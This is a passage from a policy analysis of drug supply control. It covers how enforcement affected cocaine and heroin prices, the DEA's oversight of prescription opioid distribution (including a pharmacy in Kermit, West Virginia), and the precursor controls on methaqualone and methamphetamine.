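Caulkins and Reuter infer a seller's risk, which nobody measures directly, by comparing the number of prisoners with the size of the market. Official estimates show the number of chronic users of each drug falling by about a third between 1988 and 2000, so the risk per seller must have risen a great deal. The estimates rest on weak data, however, and an earlier edition of them showed heroin use rebounding in the mid-1990s. The trend in the early 1980s is even less certain, because cocaine sales may have grown faster than imprisonment, in which case a seller faced less risk in 1985 than in 1981.

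Researchers must adjust drug prices for purity, because dealers often dilute a drug instead of charging more for it. If a gram of powder costs $100 and is half cocaine, a pure gram costs $200. *The Price and Purity of Illicit Drugs* (Fries, Anthony and colleagues, 2008) provides the main price series for 1981 to 2007, based on a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) database of seizures and undercover purchases. The database holds more than a million records, of which about 163,000 were usable for prices. Agents buy drugs to build criminal cases, so their purchases are not a random sample of the market, and the DEA requires outside users to call the records "unvalidated".

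The heroin figures are less reliable than the cocaine ones. Caulkins and Reuter use about $500 as the retail price of a gram in their worked example, so $60 is probably a price for larger deals. But heroin prices clearly fell. The drug policy office's 2004 report, as quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Historical Prices of Illicit Drugs*, describes prices for both drugs falling sharply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards, with spikes that usually lasted a year or less.

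So most of the fall came in the decade when the change in sellers' risk is least certain. In the 1990s, when the risk almost certainly rose, cocaine's price barely changed, and between 2000 and 2007 it fell by about another quarter. This timing counts against the idea that tougher sentences lowered drug prices, but falling prices are still a poor result for a policy meant to raise them.

### Why prices fell as punishment rose

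Caulkins and Reuter attribute the fall in prices during the 1980s mainly to the maturing of the cocaine market. Early in the decade, fairly affluent people supplied friends in nightclubs and other discreet places. By the end, much of the selling had moved to open street markets, where people dealt for a living. A larger market probably brought economies of scale, and buyers who knew several sellers could make them compete. Police also had to spread their attention over far more sales, an effect Kleiman described as swamping. Since the same officers pursue both drugs, the boom in cocaine may have lowered the risk of selling heroin too.

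Street dealers' labour was cheap. A study of people who sold cocaine daily in Washington, DC, in 1988 estimated that they could earn a median of $7 an hour in lawful work, which made their time worth about 13 per cent of the drug's retail value. The lowest-ranking sellers in a Chicago gang made about $470 a month in the mid-1990s, according to gang accounts that economists examined. Mass imprisonment may have increased the supply of sellers. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that people released with a criminal record struggle to find lawful jobs and return to dealing, replacing those the police have just arrested. Presumably they also accept lower pay than people with better options would.

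Arrested retail sellers would be easy to replace. Roughly a million Americans sold cocaine at retail each year, or about 3,300 in a metropolitan area of a million people. A large police operation, which arrests a few hundred sellers at once, would remove about a tenth of them, and the rest can make up the loss by ordering more from their suppliers. At higher levels the trade takes little technical skill, but a newcomer needs contacts and know-how, which people mostly pick up by working with an existing dealer. Losing a wholesaler can therefore hurt a young market that has few of them, but it does less harm in an old market, where many people already know the job.

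Traffickers also learned. Their risk of arrest seems to be highest the first few times they try a route or method, so the police lose some of their advantage as traffickers gain experience. Miami was a principal port of entry for cocaine in 1980, but by 1990 the south-western border had overtaken it. Mejía (2014), in *Yet another dimension of the ineffectiveness of supply-side interventions*, argues that enforcement itself pushes the trade to innovate, and notes that coca growers sprayed molasses on their plants to keep herbicide off the leaves.

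The slower decline after 1990 may have had different causes. Demand was falling as the users who had started at the peak grew older. People over 40 made up 15 per cent of those entering treatment for cocaine in 1992 and 47 per cent in 2006. Dealing also probably became less violent. Caulkins and Reuter's cost shares for 1990 imply that doubling the risk of prison would raise the price by 24 per cent, but halving the physical danger would lower it by 16.5 per cent, a net rise of 7.5 per cent. Nobody has measured how far the danger fell, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

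### The mark-up from farm to street

Cocaine gets most of its price at the end of its journey. Caulkins and Reuter give these prices for the late 2000s, adjusted to a pure kilogram:

| Stage | Price per pure kilogram | Share of retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Farm gate, Colombia | $800 | 0.7% |
| Export, Colombia | $2,400 | 2% |
| Wholesale by the kilogram, Los Angeles | $19,000 | 16% |
| Wholesale by the ounce, Los Angeles | $27,000 | 22% |
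| Retail, United States | $122,000 | 100% |

The last step adds $95,000, more than all the earlier ones together, although smugglers and wholesalers make the large fortunes. Each retailer sells very little cocaine, so compensation for personal risk adds more to the price of each gram. For example, a hypothetical smuggler who handles 500 kilograms a year and wants $5 million for the risk adds $10 to each gram. A street seller who wants only $50,000 but sells half a kilogram a year adds $100.

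Seizures near the source therefore raise the street price very little. If police in Colombia seize one kilogram in ten just before export, traffickers have to buy about 1.11 kilograms for each one that gets out. At $2,400 a kilogram, the extra cocaine costs about $267, or 0.2 per cent of the retail price of the delivered kilogram. Even if farmers tripled their price, that would add only $1,600, or 1.3 per cent.

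In these sums, traffickers are assumed to pass on a higher cost dollar for dollar, which Caulkins calls the additive model. In the rival multiplicative model, prices rise by the same percentage at every level, on the reasoning that many of a dealer's costs, such as the risk of theft, depend on the drug's value rather than its weight. If the import price of heroin rises from $50,000 to $75,000 a kilogram, a retail price of $500,000 rises to about $525,000 in the additive model and $750,000 in the multiplicative one.

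In the 1980s and early 1990s, cocaine prices at different levels of the trade moved together in percentage terms, as the multiplicative model predicts. But prices were mostly falling, and something else may have lowered them at every level at once. Caulkins and Reuter regard the question as open and suspect that the additive model fits the upper levels of the trade better. Cocaine prices in the United States have followed American heroin prices more closely than they have followed European cocaine prices, which suggests that they depend more on events in the United States than on conditions in the Andes.

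A seizure can matter more when it leads the police to the smugglers. In 2000, police made three large heroin seizures from one organisation that supplied Australia and Canada. The first, of 126 kilograms in Bangkok, did not put the group out of business. The second, of about 100 kilograms in Vancouver, had no detectable effect on that city's market over the next month, but it produced evidence against a front company in Fiji. The authorities then broke up the company and seized another 357 kilograms. Some officials say that operation helped start the Australian heroin shortage of 2001, though others dispute it.

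### Record production and record seizures

Cocaine production has kept growing. According to UNODC figures on ReliefWeb, production, seizures and use all reached records in 2023, with output at 3,708 tons. Cyprus Mail's *Global trade in cocaine methamphetamine is booming* (2026) puts production at about 4,100 tons in 2024, four times the level of a decade earlier. NDTV reported that seizures reached 2,275 tons in 2023, up 68 per cent in four years. It also reported that estimated output rose by a third in a single year, partly because UNODC had updated its data on crop yields.

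Dividing seizures by production overstates the share of the world's cocaine that the authorities take, because the production figure is for pure cocaine while seizure totals generally include whatever the drug was mixed with. The calculation now gives about 60 per cent.

Seizures and supply can both rise even when police intercept a larger share of the drugs. Suppose police seize 40 per cent of a 1,000-ton crop, leaving 600 tons for buyers. If the crop then grows to 4,000 tons and they seize half, seizures rise fivefold, but 2,000 tons still reach buyers. Traffickers may also send extra shipments to replace what they lose. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) notes that seizures could instead deter some traffickers, reducing supply by more than the amount seized. Since nobody knows which effect is larger, the council advised against judging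 enforcement by seizures alone.

A fall in seizures would be just as hard to interpret. Cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe increased sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), but in 2024 traffickers moved away from large shipments, often hidden among fruit. If European police seize less cocaine after that change, the reason may be that traffickers are hiding it better.

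### What illegality does and what extra policing adds

Pollack and Reuter reviewed the studies that tried to link enforcement directly to prices. They accept that prohibition keeps prices far above those in a legal market, but they found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices further, even at the level of the trade that police target, and a modest amount of weak evidence that it does not.

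The two findings are consistent because initial enforcement changes how the whole business works. Once sellers face a real prospect of arrest, they can't advertise openly or keep large stocks, and they dilute and pack by hand because machinery would be a liability in a raid. Doubling the number of police doesn't double the costs of working this way. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that most of this effect can be achieved with roughly the level of enforcement the United States had in 1980, before the great rise in imprisonment. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, likewise interprets Reuter's work as a whole to mean that lighter enforcement could achieve many of prohibition's intended benefits.

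It is hard to establish from the available data how much extra policing adds to drug prices. Officials don't assign crackdowns at random, and researchers have no good figures for the quantity of drugs on sale, so they study prices, which also respond to demand, technology and violence. Prices can also affect enforcement. If cheaper drugs lead to more dealing and the police respond with more arrests, arrests will coincide with low prices even if each arrest pushes the price up. Mejía complains that Pollack and Reuter say too little about this problem in their review. Researchers need changes in enforcement that happen for reasons unconnected with the drug market, and those are rare.

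*Drug Policing in the 21st Century* (Lehman 2024), which favours more strategic drug policing, reviews the main estimates of how enforcement affects prices. A 1998 study found no relationship between DEA enforcement and later cocaine and heroin prices. A 2006 study found lower cocaine prices where arrest rates were higher, perhaps because nervous dealers sell faster. The result most favourable to enforcement comes from Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt, who used state-level data to estimate in 2004 that 30 per cent more arrests would raise cocaine prices by 6 to 11 per cent. Lehman doesn't think any of the studies isolates the effect of enforcement.

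Even on Kuziemko and Levitt's figure, reducing consumption would take many more arrests. American police made 766,000 drug arrests in 2022, so 30 per cent more would mean about 230,000 extra arrests a year. Lehman cites a meta-analysis in which a 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by about 9 per cent overall, but by only 3 or 4 per cent among regular users. On those numbers, the extra arrests would reduce total consumption by 5 to 10 per cent and regular users' consumption by 2 to 4 per cent. The figure for regular users matters more for cocaine, because the heaviest users account for 84 per cent of spending on it. But these estimates are very uncertain, and the National Research Council's range of price elasticities for cocaine, −0.59 to −2.5, would give an overall reduction of anywhere from about 4 to 28 per cent.

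### The case for enforcement

Pollack and Reuter say their review is far from settling whether enforcement suppresses drug markets. They had few studies to review, and most covered large, established markets in countries that already punished dealers heavily. Enforcement could have a weak effect there and still have a strong one in a new market, or in a country that has barely begun to enforce its laws.

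Prices might have fallen further without the extra policing, as Kuziemko and Levitt estimate for cocaine, so their fall doesn't prove that the policing failed. A comparison with Britain gives this some support. Cocaine's price rises more steeply between wholesale and retail in the United States than in Britain, as tougher street policing there should cause. For heroin, one set of American data shows the same pattern and another shows almost no difference between the two countries.

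Enforcement can also reduce use without changing the price, by making drugs harder to find. Unlike a price rise, this doesn't lead buyers who give up to pay dealers more. The number of chronic cocaine and heroin users fell in the 1990s while the drugs stayed cheap, but Caulkins and Reuter attribute the decline mostly to ageing. Heavy users also tend to know several sellers, so making drugs harder to find may affect them less.

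The strongest argument for enforcement concerns markets that are still small. When a drug has few buyers and sellers, they struggle to find each other, and the police are not yet overwhelmed. In most models, the point of no return comes when use reaches perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its eventual level. Very few of the attractive drugs that chemists develop each decade become popular, and early enforcement may be one reason. LSD became scarce in the United States around 2001, apparently after the authorities imprisoned a few key producers. But researchers can't observe the markets that enforcement prevented, and many new drugs would have gone out of fashion anyway.

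Supply shocks can still disrupt established markets. In the Australian shortage of 2001, the price of a pure gram of heroin rose from $750 to $2,250, and overdoses fell by as much as 80 per cent within three months. In 2003 the price was still twice its old level. Caulkins and Reuter consider interdiction the most plausible cause of the shortage. Even a short disruption saves lives, and since most people who try a drug first do so within a narrow range of ages, some who can't get it at that age may never start. But governments can't order a shortage as they can order more arrests, because most past shortages depended partly on luck.

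Police can also choose their targets better. In High Point, North Carolina, they built cases against well-known dealers and used the evidence to persuade them to quit. Felbab-Brown (2014), in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, connects Pollack and Reuter's findings to opium and coca eradication, which in her view often strengthens insurgents without bankrupting them. She proposes that police concentrate on the traffickers who are most violent or best able to corrupt the state, and worry less about total supply.

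Caulkins and Reuter proposed halving the number of American drug prisoners from about 500,000 to 250,000, which they expected to have only modest effects on drug use. The country has since made part of that cut. Sawyer and Wagner (2023) counted 353,000 people locked up for drug offences, and Pew Charitable Trusts found that imprisonment fell substantially between 2009 and 2019 while arrests for possession stayed above a million a year. These years are a poor test of the prediction for heroin, though, because fentanyl took over much of the opioid market and has recently become scarcer itself.

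## Prescription opioids in the United States: leaks from a licensed and tracked supply chain

Licensed factories made prescription opioids, painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone, and the firms that moved them reported their shipments to the government. The cocaine and heroin trades, by contrast, are hidden from police. Registration and tracking therefore had a better chance of preventing diversion of prescription opioids than in almost any other drug market. But the licensed firms earned more when they sold more, and they shipped tens of billions of pills while addiction and overdose deaths were rising.

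### The closed system

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 allows only registered people and firms to make, distribute, prescribe or dispense prescription opioids. Manufacturers sell to distributors, distributors supply pharmacies, and pharmacies dispense to patients with a doctor's prescription. *City of Huntington v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, describes this as a closed system because manufacturers and distributors may sell opioids only to other registrants. The DEA has about 1.7 million registrants.

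Every year the DEA also sets a production quota for each drug, which caps manufacturers' total output. The agency bases the quota on the country's estimated medical, scientific and industrial needs, plus exports, and divides it among firms. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), the DEA office that sets these quotas also prepares the American figures for the Single Convention's estimates system.

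Manufacturers and distributors must report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to a DEA database called ARCOS, which records about 90 million transactions a year. They must also run a system to detect *suspicious orders*, defined in the rules as orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Distributors must report these orders to the DEA, and in 2007 the agency made clear that they must not ship them either. In effect, the law makes distributors check their customers, much as chip sellers are now expected to do under export rules.

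The weak point is the last step, because ARCOS tracks pills only as far as the pharmacy. State databases record prescriptions, but some states limited or refused federal investigators' access to them. People obtained OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996, by forging prescriptions, visiting one doctor after another, or going to *pill mills*, clinics that supplied large amounts of drugs for no legitimate medical purpose. These pills could leave the system with their paperwork in order, so investigators could detect the diversion in ARCOS only through unusual totals.

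### What ARCOS recorded

The public could not see company-level ARCOS data until newspapers went to court for it. Mulvihill and Perrone's *Data show many companies contributed to U.S. opioid crisis* (2019) reported that 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills went to American pharmacies between 2006 and 2012, or about 35 pills a year for every person in the country. KFF Health News' *What Does An Opioid Crisis Look Like?* (2020) describes a later release that covered eight years and brought the total above 100 billion.

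A Washington Post analysis reprinted in the Sun Journal found that six companies distributed 75 per cent of the pills in the first release. They were the wholesalers McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen and the retail chains Walgreens, CVS and Walmart. Three manufacturers made 88 per cent of the pills.

The three wholesalers' share is disputed. Keenan puts it at 90 per cent of opioid distribution, but AmerisourceBergen points out in *Understanding the ARCOS Data* (2019) that other companies shipped most of the opioids. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it seems to be right about these years. Fierce Pharma's *3 drugmakers dominated opioid supplies as 76B pills flooded the U.S* gives McKesson, the largest distributor, about 18.4 per cent, so the three can't have had more than about 55 per cent between them. By either estimate, the DEA could have monitored most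 of the trade by watching a handful of firms.

### A pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) describes Sav-Rite No. 1, a pharmacy in Kermit, a town of 406 people. Between 2006 and 2009 the pharmacy received more than 11.28 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone, or nearly 28,000 per resident. Many customers presumably came from elsewhere, so other pharmacies make a fairer comparison. Sav-Rite averaged 2.82 million doses a year, more than any of the four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same postal area received in eleven years (between 1.48 and 2.66 million each).

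McKesson supplied about half of those 11.28 million doses. In May 2007 it introduced a limit of 8,000 doses a month for hydrocodone and three other drug families, and its staff flagged Sav-Rite for follow-up. In June its lawyer told the DEA that the company had questioned all its customers except chains and veterans' hospitals. Yet in 2007 McKesson shipped Sav-Rite an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, or 289,500 in a 30-day month, 36 times the limit. It sent roughly two million more pills after the May warning before dropping the pharmacy in November, following a site visit. Its file on Sav-Rite held one document, a two-page declaration by the owner that he filled only legitimate prescriptions.

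Other distributors kept supplying the pharmacy. In March 2009 federal agents raided and closed a second pharmacy that the same owner had opened two miles away. But the DEA let Sav-Rite No. 1 keep its registration for more than two years after that, and it received another one to two million doses in that time. The committee never got a full explanation for the delay. Prosecutors often asked the DEA to hold back while they built criminal cases, and that may have happened here. The owner eventually got six months in prison.

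Shipments to Sav-Rite fell from about 3.5 million doses a year in 2006–2008 to 449,520 in 2011. That was still nearly twice what the busiest of the four Rite Aids received in an average year.

In 2018 the DEA's acting head agreed that anyone who had looked at the raw data would have noticed Kermit. Before 2010, staff mostly used ARCOS to strengthen cases against people they already suspected. The reports contained many errors, and some firms filed only every quarter, so the DEA often had to wait a year for complete data. The data were still usable, however. In January 2006 officials used three-month-old ARCOS figures to question McKesson about its sales to internet pharmacies in Florida. In West Virginia, which had one of the two highest overdose death rates in the country that year, the agency had two diversion investigators. When it finally searched the data routinely, between January 2016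 and June 2018, it found 7,680 pharmacies that had bought potentially excessive amounts of opioids.

### Quotas that rose with demand

The DEA raised the oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 kilograms in 2013, an increase of 346 per cent. It trimmed the quota slightly over the next three years but did not make a large cut until 2017, when it lowered the quota to 101,500 kilograms.

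A quota based on medical need works badly when drugs leak out through prescriptions. The DEA can't easily separate a pill mill's prescriptions from genuine ones, so both look like demand, and rising sales seem to justify a higher quota. The agency resisted for a while after OxyContin sales jumped, asking Purdue for more evidence and setting lower quotas in 2002. But it told congressional auditors that it struggled to find a level that would limit abuse and still leave enough for patients. Its rules already let it weigh any relevant factor, but did not explicitly mention diversion until 2018.

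Lower quotas would also have been imprecise, because they cap the national total but don't control whether the pills go to a hospital or to Kermit.

### Orders that distributors let through

The three wholesalers flagged any order that reached a monthly limit, which each company set for itself. AmerisourceBergen's limit was three times the pharmacy's average monthly order over the previous four months, so a pill mill could avoid being flagged by increasing its orders gradually. A pharmacy that ordered 10,000 pills a month would have a limit of 30,000. If it then ordered 29,000 a month for four months, its limit would rise to 87,000.

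Employees could also raise the limits. Over two weeks in June 2008, Cardinal raised one Williamson pharmacy's hydrocodone limit five times, to 155,000 doses a month, a fifteenfold increase. The company's files contain no reason for the increase. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies when they were close to their limits so they could ask for an increase before the company had to report their orders. Keenan notes that raising limits did not explicitly violate any DEA regulation.

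Distributors reported few of the orders they flagged. Between 2007 and 2011 AmerisourceBergen logged 775 over-limit orders from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, and reported 16 of them, about 2 per cent. McKesson reported no suspicious orders from West Virginia pharmacies until August 2013, then reported more than 10,000 by the end of 2017. The increase probably reflects McKesson's 2013 overhaul of its monitoring more than any change in pharmacies' orders. The DEA served a warrant on one of the company's warehouses the same year.

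Distributors lost business when they applied strict checks. In April 2010 a Cardinal consultant wrote that the company had been at risk of losing a large West Virginia customer because Cardinal's limits had interrupted deliveries. When one distributor dropped a pharmacy, another often took over the account, so a firm that refused to ship might lose the sale without keeping any pills off the street.

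The reports that did arrive were of little use. In 2008 the DEA built a central database for them, but it held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others sent theirs to DEA field offices, which mostly didn't upload them. When the inspector general asked for those reports, the DEA couldn't find them.

### Penalties and the power to suspend

The DEA reached settlements with all three wholesalers in 2007 and 2008. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 and another $150 million in 2017, both times over its failure to report suspicious orders. Its revenue in the 2017 financial year was about $198 billion, so the larger payment equalled less than seven hours of sales. Its profit was much smaller than its revenue, since a wholesaler passes most of its revenue on to drug makers, but fines of this size, years after the shipments, still gave it little reason to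 turn away a profitable customer.

Lawsuits later produced much larger sums. Newsday reports that thousands of state and local governments sued companies in the opioid trade, and that nationwide settlements could be worth more than $50 billion. If a company had expected in 2007 that it would have to pay its share of those settlements, it would probably have checked Kermit sooner.

The DEA could act faster by issuing an immediate suspension order, which takes effect before any hearing and stops a registrant from handling controlled drugs. In April 2016 Congress made these orders harder to issue. The agency now has to show a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that, without a suspension, someone will die, suffer serious harm or abuse a drug.

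Most of the fall in suspensions came before the 2016 law and so can't be explained by it. The DEA issued 59 suspension orders in the 2011 financial year, 14 in 2013 and only 5 in 2015. It issued 10 in 2016 and 6 in 2017, and in 2018 it issued as many as in the previous three years combined. The 2011 and 2012 figures were unusually high because of a campaign against Florida pill mills. The DEA's lawyers also became more cautious after a judge criticised the evidence in a 2012 case against Cardinal. They began asking investigators for more proof, and often for a medical expert. Relations between the two groups became so bad that investigators were reluctant to bring cases. The law may have prevented some later suspensions, but the inspector general had too little data to tell.

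### The companies' defence

Distributors argue that they do not create demand, and that they filled orders from licensed pharmacies for prescriptions written by licensed doctors. In many of the lawsuits, manufacturers argue that they stayed within the government's quotas, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019). AmerisourceBergen told Legal Newsline that distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying medicine and preventing diversion.

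Only the DEA could see what a pharmacy bought from all its suppliers, which is the distributors' best argument. A pharmacy that ordered 7,000 pills from each of five distributors would have stayed below McKesson's limit of 8,000 while buying 35,000. Until February 2018 the DEA did not show distributors how many other firms were selling a drug to a prospective customer, and for legal reasons it would not tell them which pharmacies it suspected. The distributors had also presented their monitoring programmes to the DEA, which did not object to the designs, although it warned the industry in December 2007 that it did not endorse any system.

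None of this excuses McKesson's sales in Kermit, which were 36 times the company's own limit. A statement to a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) answered the argument about lawful prescriptions by citing distributors' legal duty to know their customers. The quota defence is similarly weak, because the quota caps production and does not authorise any particular sale.

Courts have not settled the question. Cabell County and the city of Huntington took the three wholesalers to trial over 81 million pills that reached the county in eight years. Judge David Faber ruled for the wholesalers in 2022. The appeals court threw out that judgment in October 2025, partly because he had misread the wholesalers' duties under the Act. In November 2026 he ruled for them again, finding that the local governments had not proved their claim (Beck 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn't prove opioid flood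 was a 'public nuisance,' judge rules*).

### What tightening did

Once the authorities used their powers, the supply of pills shrank. In Florida, two DEA operations in 2011 and 2012 led to the suspension of 63 registrations and the closure of at least 40 pain clinics. The state also tightened its own laws, and its death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by about half between 2010 and 2012, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019) reported that opioid prescriptions fell nationally by more than 36 per cent between January 2017 and August 2019. The DEA cut quotas in those years, but doctors had also become more careful, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

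People who were already dependent on the pills could switch to other drugs. The clearest evidence comes from August 2010, when Purdue replaced OxyContin with a tablet that was much harder to crush. Crushing the old tablet let users inhale or inject its whole dose at once. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (2012), surveyed about 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 to 12.8 per cent within 21 months. In follow-up interviews, many former users said they had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

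*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the reformulation, and found that heroin deaths afterwards rose most where misuse had been highest. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the new tablet appeared. It estimated that for each opioid death the new tablet prevented, there was one more heroin death, so the combined total did not fall.

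Some researchers doubt that the tablet mattered so much. Compton, Jones and Baldwin, in *Relationship between Nonmedical Prescription-Opioid Use and Heroin Use* (2016), argue that heroin use was already rising before 2010 and that cheap, pure and accessible heroin was a major cause. The comparison between states partly weakens their argument, since cheap heroin alone wouldn't obviously do the most harm where OxyContin misuse had been highest. But the Florida crackdown came at nearly the same time, so it is hard to tell exactly what share of the deaths the new tablet caused.

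Both economic studies measure outcomes in the first years after the change, when most of those at risk were already using opioids. A smaller supply of pills could still save lives later by preventing new addictions. The inspector general cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid. Any such benefit would take years to appear, and by then fentanyl had made the illegal alternatives far more dangerous.

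## Methaqualone, methamphetamine and fentanyl: controlling the chemicals drugs are made from

When police arrest drug sellers, they remove the people the trade can most easily replace. Governments can instead restrict a chemical that drug makers need. A maker who can't get it has nothing to sell, however much risk they will accept, so this cuts supply directly rather than by raising the risk premium. The 1988 Convention required states to control such precursors, but American officials had already tried something similar with methaqualone, a sleeping pill.

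### How Quaaludes disappeared from the United States

Methaqualone is a sedative that American pharmacies sold from 1965 under the brand name Quaalude. After widespread abuse, the government placed it under strict controls in 1973. The DEA later cut the production quota from 17,468 kilograms in 1978 to 2,250 kilograms in 1983. At first the cuts did not seem to work. Between 1978 and 1980 the quota fell by nearly 57 per cent, yet emergency rooms recorded 154 per cent more cases involving the drug.

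The extra supply came from abroad. Tablet makers in Colombia pressed counterfeit Quaaludes from powder made by lawful factories in other countries. DEA's *1980 - 1985*, a chapter of the agency's history, estimates that overseas counterfeits made up 85 per cent of the methaqualone tablets Americans were abusing at the peak. The agency thought at least 120 tonnes of powder reached this trade in 1981, when lawful American supply was 7 or 8 tonnes.

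The DEA traced the powder to lawful producers in Hungary, West Germany, Austria, China and Switzerland, which it discovered one at a time. It believed the manufacturers didn't know where their product was going, because commodity brokers arranged the sales, many of them from the port of Hamburg. Some of the drums investigators seized were still labeled "methaqualone".

These seizures gave American diplomats evidence to show each government. Frontline's *the quaalude lesson* (2006) describes how Gene Haislip, a senior DEA official, travelled from one producing country to the next, asking each to stop the trade. Hungary acted at once, West Germany took longer, and Switzerland needed new legislation, which it did not pass until 1983. The treaty system also helped. In 1979 governments had moved methaqualone to a stricter schedule of the 1971 convention, which made suspicious shipments easier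 to spot, as Bayer (1983) explained in the UN's *Bulletin on Narcotics*. Even some countries outside the convention cooperated.

Seizures of methaqualone fell from nearly 58 tonnes in 1981 to less than 12 tonnes in 1982, and to about 2 tonnes in the first half of 1983. Many counterfeit tablets now contained no methaqualone, and some contained about 30 times the usual dose of diazepam, another sedative. Sellers probably wouldn't have switched if they could still get methaqualone powder, so the fall in seizures probably reflects a shortage rather than smugglers hiding their cargo better. By 1984 only two countries were making methaqualone, and Congress ended its medical use in the United States that year. Emergency rooms recorded 83 per cent fewer methaqualone cases in 1985 than in 1980.

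Other measures contributed. Investigators closed about 40 "stress clinics", which sold prescriptions to almost anyone who paid. One in New York had dispensed more than 2.5 million tablets in two years. Doctors were also losing interest in the drug, and prescriptions fell from over four million in 1973 to under 300,000 in 1982. Points' *Quaalude*, an essay on a drug-history blog, adds that regulators stepped in only eight years after the drug's launch and targeted manufacturers and prescribers instead of users. Emergency-room cases peaked in 1980, before most of the new export controls took effect, so something else must have started the decline. But the drug probably would not have nearly vanished by 1985 if Colombian tablet makers could still have bought powder by the tonne.

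Methaqualone survived in South Africa, where people know it as Mandrax. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reported in 2026 that local surveys rank it fourth among the country's drugs. Most of it comes from India and China. In 1983 the DEA already believed that most of India's output was going to illegal buyers, though not to American ones at the time. Clandestine laboratories in South Africa also make the drug, and OCCRP's *Meth Markets Booming in East and Southern Africa* (2021) describes local production that relied on chemicals from Asia.

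South Africa's laboratories are also evidence against part of the usual explanation for the American success, that methaqualone was too sophisticated for most people to make. Frontline says that only a few large manufacturers could make it, but the Institute for Security Studies says that criminals like it because it is relatively simple to make. Colombian traffickers probably gave up because buying powder had been so easy and they had cocaine to sell instead.

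### The 1995 crackdown on methamphetamine suppliers

Haislip and his colleagues expected to beat methamphetamine in the same way, since a few large manufacturers made its key ingredients. But those ingredients also went into cold medicines that millions of people bought at the pharmacy. Governments could end methaqualone production with little loss to patients, but they could not easily do the same with these medicines.

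In mid-1995 the American authorities acted against companies that were diverting precursors to illegal methamphetamine makers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked what happened next in California. It compared methamphetamine with heroin, cocaine, marijuana and alcohol, because a general change in policing or hospital practice should have affected these too. The recovery times below come from *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review of research on precursor controls.

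| Measure | Change after the crackdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

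Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana didn't change, and those for alcohol rose slightly, so it is hard to attribute the fall to anything except the shortage.

Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, which is what one would expect if demand is inelastic. If hospital admissions are a fair guide to consumption, consumption halved while the price tripled. That implies a price elasticity of about −0.63, close to the usual estimates for illegal drugs. Buyers would have spent about one and a half times as much as before, so users who stole to pay for the drug would have had no less reason to steal. This calculation is rough, since the price returned to its earlier level long before admissions did.

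The benefit was large but brief. If admissions had climbed steadily from half their old level back to normal over 18 months, the crackdown would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. American police had spent a decade imprisoning far more cocaine and heroin sellers without achieving a comparable benefit.

### New sources of methamphetamine

Congress kept extending the rules as methamphetamine makers found new sources of ingredients. Controls on wholesale sales of combination medicines took effect in 1997. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions then fell by 53 per cent in California and 77 per cent in Nevada. They began rising again after a year but were still below their old level eight years later. The next laws limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy in shops and, in some states, required a prescription.

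The shop rules closed many small laboratories. Police seizures of laboratories fell by 47 per cent in Oregon and 63 per cent in Mississippi after both states restricted store sales in 2005. But the organisations that supplied most users didn't buy cold tablets packet by packet. One study of the state laws found 36 per cent fewer laboratory seizures and no change in price, arrests or consumption.

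Freylejer and Orr's 2023 study of 39 states, which Giommoni and colleagues include, attributed the laws' small effect on price to buyers switching to Mexican supply. It estimated that the laws raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Near the border, imports grew from about 60 per cent of the market to between 75 and 85 per cent. Prices rose by only 30 to 35 per cent there, and by 40 to 55 per cent in the states farthest from Mexico.

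A precursor control can't keep a drug's price far above that of the next-cheapest source. Suppose home-made methamphetamine costs 100 a unit and a new law raises that to 250, but Mexican producers can supply all that buyers want at 135. The street price can't stay far above 135, however strictly pharmacists enforce the law.

Mexico then tightened its own rules, which worked better for a time. It restricted precursor imports in 2005, and in 2007 it closed a pharmaceutical company that was diverting them. After the closure, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas, and the share of Americans who reported using the drug in the past month fell by 45 per cent. Mexico banned the main precursor in 2008, but the ban had no measurable effect in the United States.

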